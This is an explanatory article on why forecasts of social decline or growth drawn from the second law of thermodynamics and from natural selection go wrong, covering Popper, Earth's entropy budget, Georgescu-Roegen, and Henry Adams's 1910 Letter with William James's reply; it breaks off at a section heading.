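# Forecasting society and AI from physical laws: how the arguments go wrong

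## What does it mean to base a social forecast on a law of nature?

A forecast from physical law is a prediction about society, technology or artificial intelligence (AI) with a law of nature as a premise. The usual choices are the second law of thermodynamics, which concerns how energy spreads out, and natural selection, the process by which some inherited traits become more common in a population and others rarer. Some writers have concluded from these laws that societies must decline, others that technology must keep growing, and several recent writers that the rise of AI is inevitable. People have made such forecasts for at least a century (the American historian Henry Adams was among the first), and physicists and philosophers have repeatedly objected to them.

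The shortest argument of this kind is that entropy always increases, so civilisation must decay. Entropy is a physical quantity, measured in joules per kelvin, and a physical law does describe its increase. But getting from that law to a conclusion about civilisation requires three more claims, which this short version omits.

| Piece | What it amounts to here | What would establish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
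| The law | The entropy of an isolated system never decreases | Physics |
| The conditions | Civilisation is an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings | Facts about the Earth |
| The bridge principle | When a civilisation's entropy rises, its institutions decay | Evidence about institutions, and a way to measure both sides |
| The rate | The rise is fast enough to matter in the period the forecaster has in mind | Measurements of speed |
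| The forecast | Civilisation will decay in that period | All of the above together |

Physics supplies only the top row, the law itself. The claim about conditions is false as it stands, because the Earth takes in sunlight and gives off heat to space. An author can repair it by widening the boundary to include the Sun and the space that both bodies radiate into. But the law then applies only to the total entropy, and the entropy of civilisation, a very small part of that system, may rise or fall. The bridge principle ties a physical quantity to a social one, but nobody knows how to measure the health of a parliament or a court system in joules per kelvin. Even a true bridge principle would not determine whether the decay takes ten years or ten billion.

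Physical laws can still support forecasts. A cup of hot coffee on a desk will be lukewarm in an hour or so. The law is that heat flows from hotter things to colder ones, the conditions are a cool room and no heater under the cup, and the rate comes from experience with cups. The forecast needs no bridge principle because both it and the law are about temperature. The same law applies to coffee in a good vacuum flask, but that coffee will still be hot at the end of the afternoon.

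### Laws and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper worked out the general point in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Historicists, by the definition quoted in Understanding Society's *Revisiting Popper* (2009), are social scientists who make historical prediction their main aim and hope to achieve it by finding the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends of history. Popper thought they had confused laws with trends.

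A law is a universal statement that whenever certain conditions hold, a certain result follows. A trend is a fact about one run of events, such as the growth of a country's population since 1800. Because a trend may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, Popper held that no one can base a scientific prediction on a trend alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. People extrapolate trends every day and often do well, and Popper did not deny that trends are useful to know. He objected that a trend itself needs explaining, and that until someone has explained it, nobody knows what would end it. One of his examples was Karl Marx's trend towards an accumulation of the means of production, which Popper remarked one would hardly expect to persist in a rapidly shrinking population.

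A true law doesn't give a prediction by itself. Popper's example, which Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints, is a breaking thread. The prediction that the thread will break follows from two universal statements and two particular ones. The universal statements are that every thread of a given structure breaks under any load above some characteristic weight, and that for this structure the weight is one pound. The particular statements, which Popper called the initial conditions, are that this is a thread of that structure and that someone has hung two pounds on it. Without the initial conditions, the universal statements are still true, but nobody can deduce from them that any thread will ever break.

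Most scientific predictions are conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict unconditionally that an eclipse will occur on a fixed date, and Popper suspected that the success of astronomy had given historicists their model. But astronomers can do this only because they know the present state of the solar system and because empty space keeps almost everything else from disturbing it. Popper concluded that long-range prophecy of this kind works only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent, and he did not think modern society was one of them.

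Popper also argued against historical forecasting in general. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge affects the course of history, and that nobody can know now what people will discover only later, so nobody can predict the course of history. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his 1957 preface, where he limited this refutation to developments that new knowledge may influence and allowed that social scientists can test theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. His argument therefore applies to forecasts about technology, which are mostly about new knowledge, but has little force against a forecast of how many seventy-year-olds a country will have in twenty years.

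According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper had not shown that laws of social development cannot exist, and that Marx had not mistaken trends for laws. Even if both points are right, they don't help the argument from entropy. That argument relies on a law of physics rather than a law of society, and a forecast based on a physical law still needs initial conditions.

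People also differ from threads in that they can react to a forecast. *Philosophy and Ideology* (Jordan, 1963) discusses prophecies that come true because people act as if the event were bound to happen. When enough depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. A forecast of decline, or of unstoppable technical growth, can likewise change the conditions it depends on, so even if it came true, that would be poor evidence for the law it was based on.

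### The laws themselves

The first law of thermodynamics is that energy can change form but its total amount stays the same. A power station turns the chemical energy of coal into electricity and waste heat, which together equal the energy the coal released.

The second law is that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. In practice it rises until the system has settled down, then stays constant. The chemist Frank Lambert described the law in a way that is easier to picture: energy tends to spread out from where it is concentrated, unless something hinders it. *Thermodynamics, entropy and disorder in futures studies* (Floyd, 2007) follows his description closely. For example, a hot pan cools as it warms the kitchen, and the warm kitchen never makes it hot again. For engineers, the law rules out any engine that runs in a cycle and turns all the heat it takes in into useful work.

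Physicists classify systems by what they exchange with their surroundings. An isolated system exchanges neither energy nor matter, a closed system exchanges energy but not matter, and an open system exchanges both. A perfect vacuum flask would be isolated, a corked bottle is closed, and a candle flame, a human body and a city are open. The Earth is nearly closed, because little matter enters or leaves it, but it is far from isolated.

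Lambert's qualifier "unless something hinders it" matters because the second law gives the direction of a change but not its timing. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen would release energy by turning into water, yet at room temperature it can sit unchanged until a spark sets it off. Explaining that delay requires kinetics, the study of how fast processes run. Lambert called the spreading of energy time's arrow and chemical kinetics time's clock, and he said the delay could last anywhere from milliseconds to millennia.

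Floyd also warns that scientists arrived at these laws by studying matter whose particles exchange energy at the scale of atoms and molecules, so extending them to anything else goes beyond the evidence. The laws do hold for a city's fuel, steel and food, which are matter. Whether they have any bearing on public order is a separate question, and the fact that physicists also use the word "order" doesn't settle it.

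Natural selection requires that individuals in a population differ, that offspring tend to inherit the differences, and that some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Under these conditions, traits that help individuals reproduce in their environment tend to become more common. If the environment changes, the same process can reverse the trend. When soot blackened the trees of industrial England, dark peppered moths multiplied because they were harder for birds to see, and the pale form came back when the air became cleaner.

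Selection therefore has no built-in direction towards greater size, complexity or intelligence, though particular lineages have moved in those directions for long periods. Popper accepted natural selection as one of the causal laws at work in the history of life, but he would not call the history itself a law, because it has happened only once. He compared anyone who tried to predict the future from that history to someone watching a single caterpillar, who could not learn from even the most careful observation to expect a butterfly.

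### Four ways to go wrong

Authors who argue from physical law mostly quote the law correctly, or nearly so. The damage tends to be in the other pieces.

An argument begs the question when one of its premises already contains the conclusion, as when someone argues that a neighbour can't be trusted because he is a liar. If a forecaster defines "social entropy" as the decay of institutions and then says that social entropy is rising, he has asserted that institutions are decaying without deriving it from physics.

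Special pleading means exempting a case from a rule without an independent reason, as when a driver wants the speed limit enforced on everyone else but thinks being in a hurry excuses him. If an author counts each declining empire as an instance of the second law of thermodynamics and each flourishing one as a temporary exception, he is no longer stating the conditions under which the law applies, and no event could count against his claim.

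A strained analogy applies a conclusion about one thing to another that lacks the feature that made the conclusion true. A cupboard has a fixed volume, so when it is full each new item displaces an old one, but it doesn't follow that someone who learns Portuguese will lose their French. In a social forecast, this is a flaw in the bridge principle. Energy spreads through a gas because its molecules collide and share it, so anyone who expects authority to spread through a state in the same way has to identify something in the state that does what the collisions do.

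An argument has mismatched rates when it cites a process that runs on one timescale to support a forecast on another. For example, a buyer might turn down a granite house because granite weathers away, which is true but happens too slowly to matter to the buyer. When an argument from physical law makes this mistake, the error is in the rate, which the author often hasn't stated.

The faults can be hard to tell apart in practice, partly because authors move between them. If critics object that an analogy between heat and social disorder is strained, an author may reply that by "entropy" he just means disorder. This makes the bridge principle true by definition, but the argument then begs the question.

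### Why people reach for physics

Floyd wrote for people who study the future professionally, and he began with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *New Scientist* in 2005, Kurzweil had compared forecasting computer power to the physics of gases. No one can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict how the whole gas behaves. Kurzweil suggested that the combined efforts of many unpredictable inventors might be predictable in the same way. Floyd could see why this appeals to futurists, who increasingly accept that the world is hard to predict and can find comfort in a link to fundamental law.

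Floyd went on to list more than two dozen works that, in his judgement, misuse the second law, including books and articles in ecological economics, systems theory and futures studies. The list is evidence that the misuse is widespread among serious writers, but it can't show what proportion of works misuse the law, since Floyd didn't count the ones that get it right. He also applied a strict standard, Lambert's wording, which put the physicists Erwin Schrödinger and Stephen Hawking on the list too.

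One of Floyd's cases is a 2004 article in the journal *Futures*, in which Lawn built an economic model on what he took to be the laws of thermodynamics. Lawn concluded that the present generation has an ethical duty to preserve natural capital and control population growth. Floyd thought, for other reasons, that this future might well be a good one, but he objected that the thermodynamics was wrong and that its scientific tone could give the conclusion undeserved credibility. He observed that readers of long-range forecasts are badly placed to resist this, because there is no final test of a claim about the distant future, and a lifelike story can persuade them in place of an argument.

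In 2013, on his blog Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll answered a blogger who had argued that social entropy is rising ever faster because modern empires have been shorter-lived than ancient ones. Carroll called the second law "an irresistible temptation" for anyone inclined to apply grand scientific ideas to society, including himself. He thought the temptation began with loosely equating entropy with disorder, since anyone who does so can find confirmation by looking out of the window. He replied that society is nothing like a closed system (he meant isolated, in stricter terms) and that order readily appears in one part of the world while entropy rises in the whole. He also doubted the historical pattern, since the Roman, Persian and Chinese empires did not follow earlier ones that had lasted ten times as long. A commenter added that Alexander's empire and the Qin dynasty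 were very brief. Carroll did not object to using physics as a source of ideas about society, only to using it carelessly.

The belief that societies must decay is much older than thermodynamics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that Popper found a "law of decay" in Plato, in which the ideal city degenerates into rule by soldiers, then oligarchy, then democracy, and finally dictatorship. Classicists have disputed much of Popper's reading, but Plato did describe that sequence, more than two thousand years before Rudolf Clausius defined entropy in 1865. Plato described this decline without the second law, which is some reason to suspect that modern writers who cite the law would have reached the same conclusion without it.

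## Does the second law of thermodynamics imply that societies decline?

The entropy that Rudolf Clausius defined in 1865 has to do with heat and temperature. In modern notation, his second law reads:

dS ≥ δQ/T

Here dS is a small change in a body's entropy S, δQ is a small amount of heat that enters the body, and T is the absolute temperature, in kelvin, at which it enters. The two sides are equal if the change is reversible, meaning that the slightest change in conditions could make it run backwards. In real processes the left side is larger.

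Suppose 1,000 joules of heat pass from a large block of metal at 600 K to another at 300 K. The hot block loses 1,000/600, or about 1.7, joules per kelvin of entropy, and the cold block gains 1,000/300, or about 3.3. Total entropy rises by about 1.7 joules per kelvin. We never see the heat flow back unaided, because total entropy would have to fall by the same amount.

No heat crosses the boundary of an isolated system, so δQ is zero and the system's entropy cannot fall. But the formula also covers bodies that exchange heat. When a body gives off heat, δQ is negative and its entropy can fall, as happens when food cools in a refrigerator. Anyone who derives social decline from the second law therefore has to explain why a society should be treated as an isolated system.

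Ludwig Boltzmann later connected entropy to the behaviour of molecules:

S = k ln W

W is the number of microscopic arrangements, or microstates, compatible with what an observer can measure, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The logarithm makes the entropy of two gases together equal the sum of their separate entropies. If one gas has W₁ possible arrangements and the other has W₂, the pair has W₁ × W₂, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

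In Boltzmann's account, entropy rises because molecules keep colliding and rearranging, and nearly all the arrangements they could reach belong to high-entropy states. Writers on society usually use this statistical version of the second law.

### Four coins and a civilisation

Chris Crawford starts from this kind of counting in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Erasmatazz, 2025). He imagines four coins in a box. Each can land heads or tails, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 arrangements. Six have two heads, four have three heads, four have one head, one is all heads and one is all tails. Someone who sets up four heads and then shakes the box will find something else 15 times out of 16.

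Crawford next considers a human body in a blender. The same matter can form a mess in vastly more ways than it can form a living person, so no amount of shaking would bring the person back. He argues that civilisations are also complicated structures, and that the more complicated they are, the more easily they fall apart. He estimates that the Near East took about 200 years to recover from the disasters of around 1200 BCE, while Europe took perhaps 500 to recover from the fall of the more advanced Roman Empire. A loaf of bread now depends on seed companies, diesel, spare parts, flour mills, plastic bags and a payment system, and Crawford thinks that people starve if a single step fails. He compares a civilisation to a house of cards that has more storeys the more complex it is, and attributes its fragility to the second law.

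His counting is correct, but the number of arrangements gives their probabilities only if something makes them all equally likely. Shaking does this for coins because it affects heads and tails alike, and collisions do it for the molecules of a gas. A bakery has no comparable process. Countless ways of combining flour, water and heat don't produce bread, but the baker picks one of the few that do, and repeats it the next morning because customers pay for it. We therefore can't learn much about how often bakers fail by counting the ways they could.

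Crawford's two historical examples also fit his blender analogy badly. By his own account, both civilisations recovered in a few centuries, whereas the contents of the blender would never reassemble.

The analogy also leaves out repair. Imagine a hundred coins, all heads up, and a machine that picks one at random every minute and tosses it. If nobody intervenes, the coins drift towards fifty heads and fifty tails. If a child turns over one tail a minute, there is never more than one tail. If the machine tosses ten coins a minute and the child still turns over only one, the number of tails settles at around forty. The number of possible arrangements is the same in all three cases, and the outcome depends on how fast the machine works compared with the child. The child satisfies the second law by using energy and giving off heat, but the law doesn't determine either speed.

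Crawford may still be right that modern societies are fragile. He points out that millions of civilians died in the Second World War because the fighting disrupted supplies of food and medicine, and this is real evidence of dependence on long supply chains. But length alone doesn't determine how reliable a chain is. If a chain has twenty links and each works on 99 days out of 100, independently of the others, the whole chain fails on almost one day in five. Give every link a spare that is just as reliable and fails independently, and the chain fails on about one day in 500, though it now has twice as many parts. Wars and earthquakes tend to knock out the spares too, which is a good reason to worry about them. To find out how fragile the bread supply is, someone would have to study mills, lorries and stocks of grain. (Crawford has a separate argument, about human adaptation lagging behind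 change, which does not rest on the coins.)

### Why entropy is not disorder

The coin argument is appealing partly because people think of entropy as a scientific name for disorder. Boltzmann described a rise in entropy as a change from order to disorder. Floyd explains that Boltzmann was describing how energy is distributed among molecules, at a time when many scientists still doubted that atoms existed. Later writers applied the phrase to the arrangement of visible things, such as desks and cities.

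The two kinds of order can move in opposite directions. Floyd's example is a solution that holds more dissolved salt than it stably can. When crystals begin to form, the dissolved particles settle into a regular lattice, which most people would call more orderly. In some reusable hand warmers, clicking a metal disc makes the liquid crystallize and release heat. The heat raises the entropy of the surroundings by more than forming the lattice lowers the entropy of the material, so total entropy increases as the crystals grow. Floyd adds that calling the crystal "orderly" depends on a person's standard of orderliness, and that people's standards may differ.

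A thousand numbered sheets of paper can be stacked in 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 different orders. If each order counts as a separate arrangement in Boltzmann's formula, shuffling a sorted stack adds about 8×10⁻²⁰ joules per kelvin to its entropy. Warming the stack by one degree adds roughly 20 joules per kelvin, which is more than 10²⁰ times as much. The entropy of a government archive therefore depends on how much paper it holds and how warm the room is, and hardly at all on whether anyone can find a file, just as the entropy of a parliament building hardly changes after a coup.

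Writers disagree about whether entropy should be described as disorder. *Can entropy be defined for, and the Second Law applied to living systems?* (2017) rejects the identification as totally unfounded. Others have used "disorder" as a teaching aid, and it gives the right answer for two gases mixing in a jar. Floyd reports that Lambert, who campaigned against the word, got at least fifteen chemistry textbooks to replace it with his description of energy spreading out. Even the teachers who kept the word were describing molecules, so their usage doesn't support a forecast about public order.

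### The Earth's entropy budget

A defender of the decline argument could drop the coin example and the word "disorder" and argue from physics alone. Cities are made of matter and burn fuel, and they constantly produce entropy. If this entropy could not leave the city, it would eventually destroy it.

The Earth can shed entropy to space. It absorbs about 1.2×10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates almost exactly the same power. Sunlight has the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 K, while the Earth radiates as if it were at about 255 K. Dividing each flow's power by its temperature, as in Clausius's formula, gives the entropy it carries per second.

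| Flow | Power | Temperature | Entropy flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunlight absorbed | 1.2×10¹⁷ W | 5,800 K | 0.2×10¹⁴ W/K |
| Heat radiated to space | 1.2×10¹⁷ W | 255 K | 4.7×10¹⁴ W/K |
| Net export of entropy | none | | 4.5×10¹⁴ W/K |

A watt per kelvin is one joule per kelvin each second. The outgoing energy equals the incoming energy but carries more than twenty times as much entropy.

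This simple sum is somewhat low. A body that radiates into empty space emits light carrying a third more entropy than the body loses, because the process is irreversible. Gibbins and Haigh (2020) included this effect in *Entropy production rates of the climate* and obtained between 1,279 and 1,312 milliwatts per square metre per kelvin in three model climates. That is about 6.6×10¹⁴ watts per kelvin over the whole planet, and the extra third explains most of the difference from the simple sum. Only 27 to 48 of those milliwatts come from winds, rain and other processes in matter. Most of the rest arises when sunlight turns into heat and the heat radiates away.

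In a steady state, as Gibbins and Haigh explain, the entropy that leaves the Earth equals the entropy that arrives plus the entropy produced on Earth. The planet's own entropy therefore stays roughly constant, and exporting entropy doesn't make the Earth as a whole ever more orderly. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) compares the planet to a refrigerator, which needs a constant supply of energy to stay cold. Hurricanes, the water cycle and living things would all run down without the flow of energy from the Sun. A letter titled *Evolution and Earth's Entropy* (2010) argues that the Earth's entropy falls, because heat arrives by day at a higher temperature than it leaves by night. But that comparison only shows that more entropy leaves than arrives. The planet's entropy would fall only if processes on Earth produced less entropy than the difference.

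Creationists have used the second law against evolution much as other writers have used it against civilisation, and physicists have tested the creationists' argument with calculations. Daniel Styer estimated in 2008 that evolution lowers entropy by at most about 300 joules per kelvin each second, a tiny fraction of the entropy the Earth exports in that time. He assumed that organisms become a thousand times less probable every century. Bunn (2009), in *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics*, accepted his conclusion but thought this factor was far too low. Bunn calculated that assembling just the proteins of one bacterium would require a factor of at least 10²⁵ per century, even if evolution had four billion years to do it.

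So Bunn looked for an upper limit that didn't depend on such a guess. He imagined a dead Earth on which every atom now in a living thing floats in the atmosphere as part of a simple gas, and he assigned living matter an entropy of zero, which is lower than its true value. These assumptions exaggerate the difference in entropy between the dead Earth and the living one, but it still came to only about 10⁴⁴ times Boltzmann's constant. Sunlight falling on the Earth produces that much entropy in less than a year.

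Human energy use is small on this scale. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). That is an average of about 1.9×10¹³ watts, or about 1/6,000 of the power the planet absorbs from the Sun. If all this energy ends up as heat near the Earth's surface, it produces entropy at about 7×10¹⁰ watts per kelvin. The planet already exports entropy at thousands of times that rate, so a society that used this much energy could still get rid of the entropy it produced.

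In Nautilus' *The Idea of Entropy Has Led Us Astray*, the biologist Aaron Hirsh blames most misuses of the second law, including its use to explain why societies collapse, on neglect of the word "isolated". He proposes a further law, that no system is isolated. This is a useful warning, but taken literally it would wrongly suggest that the second law doesn't constrain societies. The law still holds for the wider system that Bunn used, and it applies to a city too, as long as the calculation includes the heat and matter crossing the city's boundary.

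The open-system reply shows that the second law does not require societies to decline, but not that they will flourish. The Moon also absorbs sunlight at 5,800 K and radiates the energy away at a much lower temperature, and nothing lives there. A society can use only free energy, the part of its energy that can do work. *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?* (2022) treats the generation of free energy from sunlight as the limit that matters for people and other living things. Human activity looks much larger by this measure. According to *Understanding the Earth as a whole system* (2020), photosynthesis produces about 220×10¹² watts of chemical free energy, and the world's energy supply equals nearly a tenth of that. The 2022 paper also gives grounds for optimism, since some human technology converts sunlight more effectively than photosynthesis does.

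### Georgescu-Roegen and the entropy of matter

Energy reaches the Earth from outside, but almost no matter does. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen based the most influential case for eventual decline on this difference, chiefly in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971). He attacked the standard textbook diagram of the economy, in which goods and money circulate between households and firms. The diagram shows no resources entering from nature and no waste leaving, so the circulation could in theory continue for ever.

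Georgescu-Roegen used an hourglass to describe how people use up matter and energy, in a passage that Poisson (2011) quotes at length in *Implications of Modern Non-Equilibrium Thermodynamics for Georgescu-Roegen's Macro-Economics*. The upper half holds "matter-energy" that people can use, the lower half holds what they can't, and nobody can turn the glass over. The Sun supplies new energy, but Georgescu-Roegen held that matter degrades too, through friction, erosion, chemical breakdown and dispersal. He argued that some matter always escapes recycling, even by living things, so the usable stock must run out if Earth exchanges no matter with space.

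From this he drew a rough forecast. If S is the remaining stock of terrestrial resources (no longer entropy) and r is the average amount that people use each year, the industrial phase of human history can last at most S/r years. At a thousand units a year, a stock of a million units would last a thousand years, and faster economic growth would shorten the time. He wrote that "every baby born now means one human life less in the future" (quoted in Merlo and Barandiaran, 2024, *Beyond fatalism*). He concluded that even a shrinking economy could not last for ever unless it shrank towards nothing.

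Floyd objects that Georgescu-Roegen never showed why laws about energy should extend to matter in this way. Entropy belongs to a particular system with a stated boundary, so "the entropy of matter" has no meaning without specifying which matter, where and in what condition. Floyd also finds no basis for the claim that the second law makes complete recycling impossible. Lawn, who published the 2004 economic model, took that claim from this tradition.

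Scattering a material raises entropy, because its atoms can occupy many more positions, and undoing it takes work. The least work needed to recover a dissolved atom from water is kT ln(1/x), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and x is the fraction of particles that are atoms of that material. For a kilogram of copper dissolved at one atom per billion water molecules, at room temperature, this comes to about 0.8 megajoules, the energy in less than two tablespoons of petrol. A real plant would need far more, since it would have to process nearly 300,000 tonnes of water. So dispersal can make a material too expensive to recover in practice, but the second law does not rule out recovering it when energy keeps arriving from outside.

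The formula S/r also contains no temperature, heat or entropy, and it would apply equally well to any finite stock, such as a cellar of wine. The arithmetic is sound for a given deposit used at a constant rate, but applying it to all of industry requires a value for S, which depends on what people know how to use. Uranium ore, for example, was nearly worthless as a source of energy before the discovery of fission. Poisson similarly criticises Georgescu-Roegen for fixing the boundaries of his analysis in advance and then treating them as the ultimate limits of the economy. In Poisson's own model, a civilisation can lengthen its remaining life by passing certain thresholds of energy flow, though the model is a conceptual sketch and he doesn't offer it as a measured forecast.

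The economist Jeffrey Young went further in *Is the Entropy Law Relevant to the Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity?* (1991). He argued that mainstream economists were right to ignore the entropy law, because their models of long-run growth already allowed for limited resources and diminishing returns. He also called entropy an anthropomorphic concept, tied to what people find useful and therefore defined by current technology. Daly (1992), a leading ecological economist, replied in a paper with the same title plus *Yes, of Course It Is!* He argued that even if entropy is anthropomorphic, technology doesn't necessarily define it.

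Daly was right about that. The entropy of a tank of steam depends on which properties an engineer chooses to measure, but once she has chosen them, its value is the same whether she owns a modern turbine or an old pump. An engine running between 600 K and 300 K can turn at most half its heat into work, and no invention will raise that limit. In another comment on Young's article, Townsend disputed Young's claim that the law applies to energy but not to matter. The copper example supports Townsend on this point, but it doesn't show that exhaustion is inevitable.

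The two replies weaken Young's definition of entropy more than his main point. An economist forecasting whether copper will be scarce in 2050 needs to know the size and quality of the deposits, the cost of energy, the rate of recycling and the price of substitutes, and the entropy law provides none of these. The law does rule out some growth models, such as those in which machines can replace energy without limit. Georgescu-Roegen insisted that one material can often replace another but that nothing can replace free energy itself. An essay on the website Resilience argues that without the second law people could reuse the same matter and energy for ever, and that scarcity would disappear. This is a fair explanation of why resources cost anything, but it applies equally to rich and poor countries and to growing and shrinking economies.

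Scarce resources are also limited in different ways. Daly, in *Terrestrial and Solar Resources in a Steady State Economy*, followed Georgescu-Roegen in distinguishing the two sources that people live on. The Sun's stock of energy is practically infinite, but its light arrives at a limited rate and is thinly spread. Minerals and fossil fuels lie in concentrated deposits that people can use as fast as they like until they are gone. Fossil fuels still provided 86 per cent of the world's energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, so Georgescu-Roegen's worry about living off a stock applies to most of the present supply. Merlo and Barandiaran call the wider doctrine a form of fatalism because it treats every use of energy as drawing on a budget that can only shrink. They regard the burning of fossil fuels as a correctable fault in how people have organised things, not a thermodynamic necessity.

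### Order needs a supply

A more modest claim is much easier to defend. In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Steven Pinker observes that only a tiny fraction of the possible states of the world are useful to people, so an undirected disturbance will usually make things worse. A sand castle left overnight on a beach will be gone by morning because most of the ways that wind, waves and small children can rearrange the grains don't form a castle. People use energy and information to maintain useful order.

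Pinker's lesson is nearly the opposite of Crawford's. He argues that wealth needs a special explanation but poverty doesn't. In his view, people who overlook this tend to see every unsolved problem as a sign that their country is heading for disaster, and he recommends working on the problems.

The claim has exceptions. Shaking a jar of mixed nuts sorts them by bringing the large ones to the top, and rivers sort gravel by size. But it works well as a rule of thumb for roofs, railways and software, and it avoids the gaps in the coin argument because it covers only undirected disturbances and accounts for repair. Pinker's further claim that the second law defines the ultimate purpose of life goes beyond physics.

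Thomas Homer-Dixon's book *The Upside of Down* appears to take a similar approach to whole societies. According to a commenter on Preposterous Universe, the book argues that growing complexity leaves societies more exposed to energy shortages, which the commenter thought less simplistic than the usual appeal to entropy. Related arguments concern how much energy it takes to obtain energy. All of these arguments imply decline only if the energy supply falls short of what a society needs, which has to be determined by measurement.

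Total energy supply has grown so far, though this trend could end. The Energy Institute reports that world energy demand has increased six-fold in 75 years, and that supply rose by 1.7 per cent in 2025. The same review describes how the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in late February 2026 exposed how much many countries depended on imported fuel. India had been importing 86 per cent of the oil it used, and Europe 75 per cent. An energy shortage can seriously harm a society, but this one came from a conflict over a shipping route, which no one could have deduced from the second law.

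Maintenance also requires more than energy. Suppose a court receives 1,000 new cases a month and its judges can decide 950. Its backlog will grow by 50 cases a month, however much electricity the building has, until the judges work faster, fewer people sue or the government appoints more judges. A forecast of the court's decline would require those two rates and some idea of whether the government intends to appoint more judges.

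## How do these arguments assume their conclusions or excuse their exceptions?

Unlike Crawford, whose argument about coins goes wrong only after a correct count, the historian Henry Adams made his mistake when he decided what to count as energy. In *A Letter to American Teachers of History* (1910), he argued that if physicists were right about the second law, human society must be running down with the rest of the universe, and historians would have to decide whether to teach it that way.

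### What Adams assumed

Adams began with the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who in 1852 announced a universal tendency for mechanical energy to dissipate. Thomson added that living matter "probably" never reverses the tendency. Adams noticed that by 1910 biologists were treating Thomson's guess as an axiom, without the "probably".

Adams spread his case over two hundred ironic pages and gave much of it to an imaginary physicist. Without the irony, it runs roughly as follows:

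1. The total amount of energy never changes, but energy loses its power to do work, and nothing restores what is lost.
2. Living things run on energy that ends up as heat, so "vital energy" obeys this law.
3. Whatever does work is a form of energy. Societies do work, so there is a "social energy", which is a form of vital energy. Thought is another form.
4. Social energy and thought must therefore degrade.
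5. An honest history of mankind would be a history of decline.

Thomson and his successors could support the first two steps, at least for an isolated system. The argument goes wrong at the third, where "energy" can mean two things. If it means what physicists mean, the step is acceptable, since a resting adult turns food into heat at about 100 watts, and the brain accounts for about 20 of them. But then the fourth step means only that people give off heat and need to eat again, which was as true of the builders of Chartres Cathedral as of the clerks of 1910. If "energy" means vigour, creativity or public spirit, the fourth step would be a substantive claim about society. But nobody has shown that vigour obeys the second law, and anyone who says it does is already assuming that societies decline.

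Adams justified the third step by writing that a professor of history can hardly deny that social energy is a true form of energy, because his whole job is to describe what it does. By the same reasoning, market pressure would be a true form of pressure, measurable in pascals, because journalists report on it.

An argument begs the question when it relies on a premise that no one would have reason to accept without already believing the conclusion. This definition is more careful than the one given by the example of the lying neighbour, and it needs to be, because the premises of every valid argument together contain its conclusion. To apply it to Adams, we can imagine a reader who doubts that societies decline and ask what could persuade her of the third step in the sense that he needs. Measurements of body heat would not, and Adams offered no other evidence.

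He also needed a way to rank periods of history by their energy, and here his reasoning is more plainly circular. His imaginary physicist says that "Reason is the last in time, and therefore the lowest in tension." The physicist puts the peak of human energy in an age of religious and artistic feeling, perhaps that of the Crusades and the Gothic churches, and says it has fallen ever since. If later periods count as weaker because they are later, the ranking will show decline whatever happened in history.

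Adams knew of the obvious counter-evidence. By his figures, coal alone was giving people some fifty million horsepower, and they could produce temperatures of 3,000°C. He had the physicist reply that so much mechanical power would swamp the human mind, as the ocean dissolves a crystal of salt. He therefore counted more power as decline, and presumably would have counted less power as decline too. He also listed worries reported in European newspapers, including falling birth rates, suicide, insanity, drugs and young people's eyesight, but admitted that the same press reported fewer deaths and less illiteracy. His own method fits his remark elsewhere in the book that "history can be written in one sense just as easily as in another".

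Near the end of the *Letter*, Adams quotes the best answer to it available in 1910, from the French physicist Bernard Brunhes. Brunhes wrote that the degradation of energy is no evidence against evolution, since more perfect organisms can appear while useful energy is constantly being lost. He thought the same of civilisation, and ruled out only an absolute law of universal progress. But he also wrote that these developments give the "impression" of a gain, and Adams replied on the physicists' behalf that this impression was an illusion produced by the levelling of energies. Adams could say this only because he had already assumed that progress must be a rise in energy.

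### James's reply

The philosopher William James answered Adams in a letter of 17 June 1910. He agreed that the universe had started with a stock of useful energy, that everything since had come from that energy running down, and that human history would eventually end. But he denied that any of this bears on what happens before then. A dinosaur's brain, he wrote, may exchange energy as intensely as a man's, but it can only move a dinosaur's muscles. A man's brain moves much weaker muscles, yet with them he can write books and describe Chartres Cathedral.

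James compared the universe to a reservoir that is emptying through many small channels. We care which channels the water goes into, and a channel's importance has nothing to do with its size. He told Adams that Adams seemed to treat "quantity and distribution of energy as if they formed one question".

James sent two more illustrations on postcards. In the first, a clock's falling weights drive its hands, which use the same energy each day however far the weights have fallen. Whether the hands show progress or decay depends on the figures on the dial. The second was a hydraulic ram, a pump that uses the flow of a brook to lift some of the water to a house. James wrote that the ram lifts the same amount however full the brook is, and that the value of its work depends on what the household does with the water.

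James was right that the quantity of energy available doesn't determine which of the possible things people will do. An LED lamp gives as much light from about 9 watts as a filament bulb gives from 60, so a lamp's wattage is a poor guide to how well anyone can read by it. But James overstated the case when he called the second law "wholly irrelevant" to history, apart from setting its end. The quantity of energy still limits what people can do. A hydraulic ram pumps less when the brook runs low, and a country that loses half its fuel has to give something up.

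Admirers of James's letter tend to praise the man more than the reasoning. Oliver (2023), in *A real education*, a post on the William James Society's forum, quotes the biographer Robert Richardson, who compared the scene to the death of Socrates. Another member replied that James could call the law irrelevant because he was really asking how to spend a life. That reply underrates James's argument, which answered Adams on physical grounds. The same amount of energy can drive very different events, and anyone can accept that whatever they think about how to live.

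### Was the *Letter* a joke?

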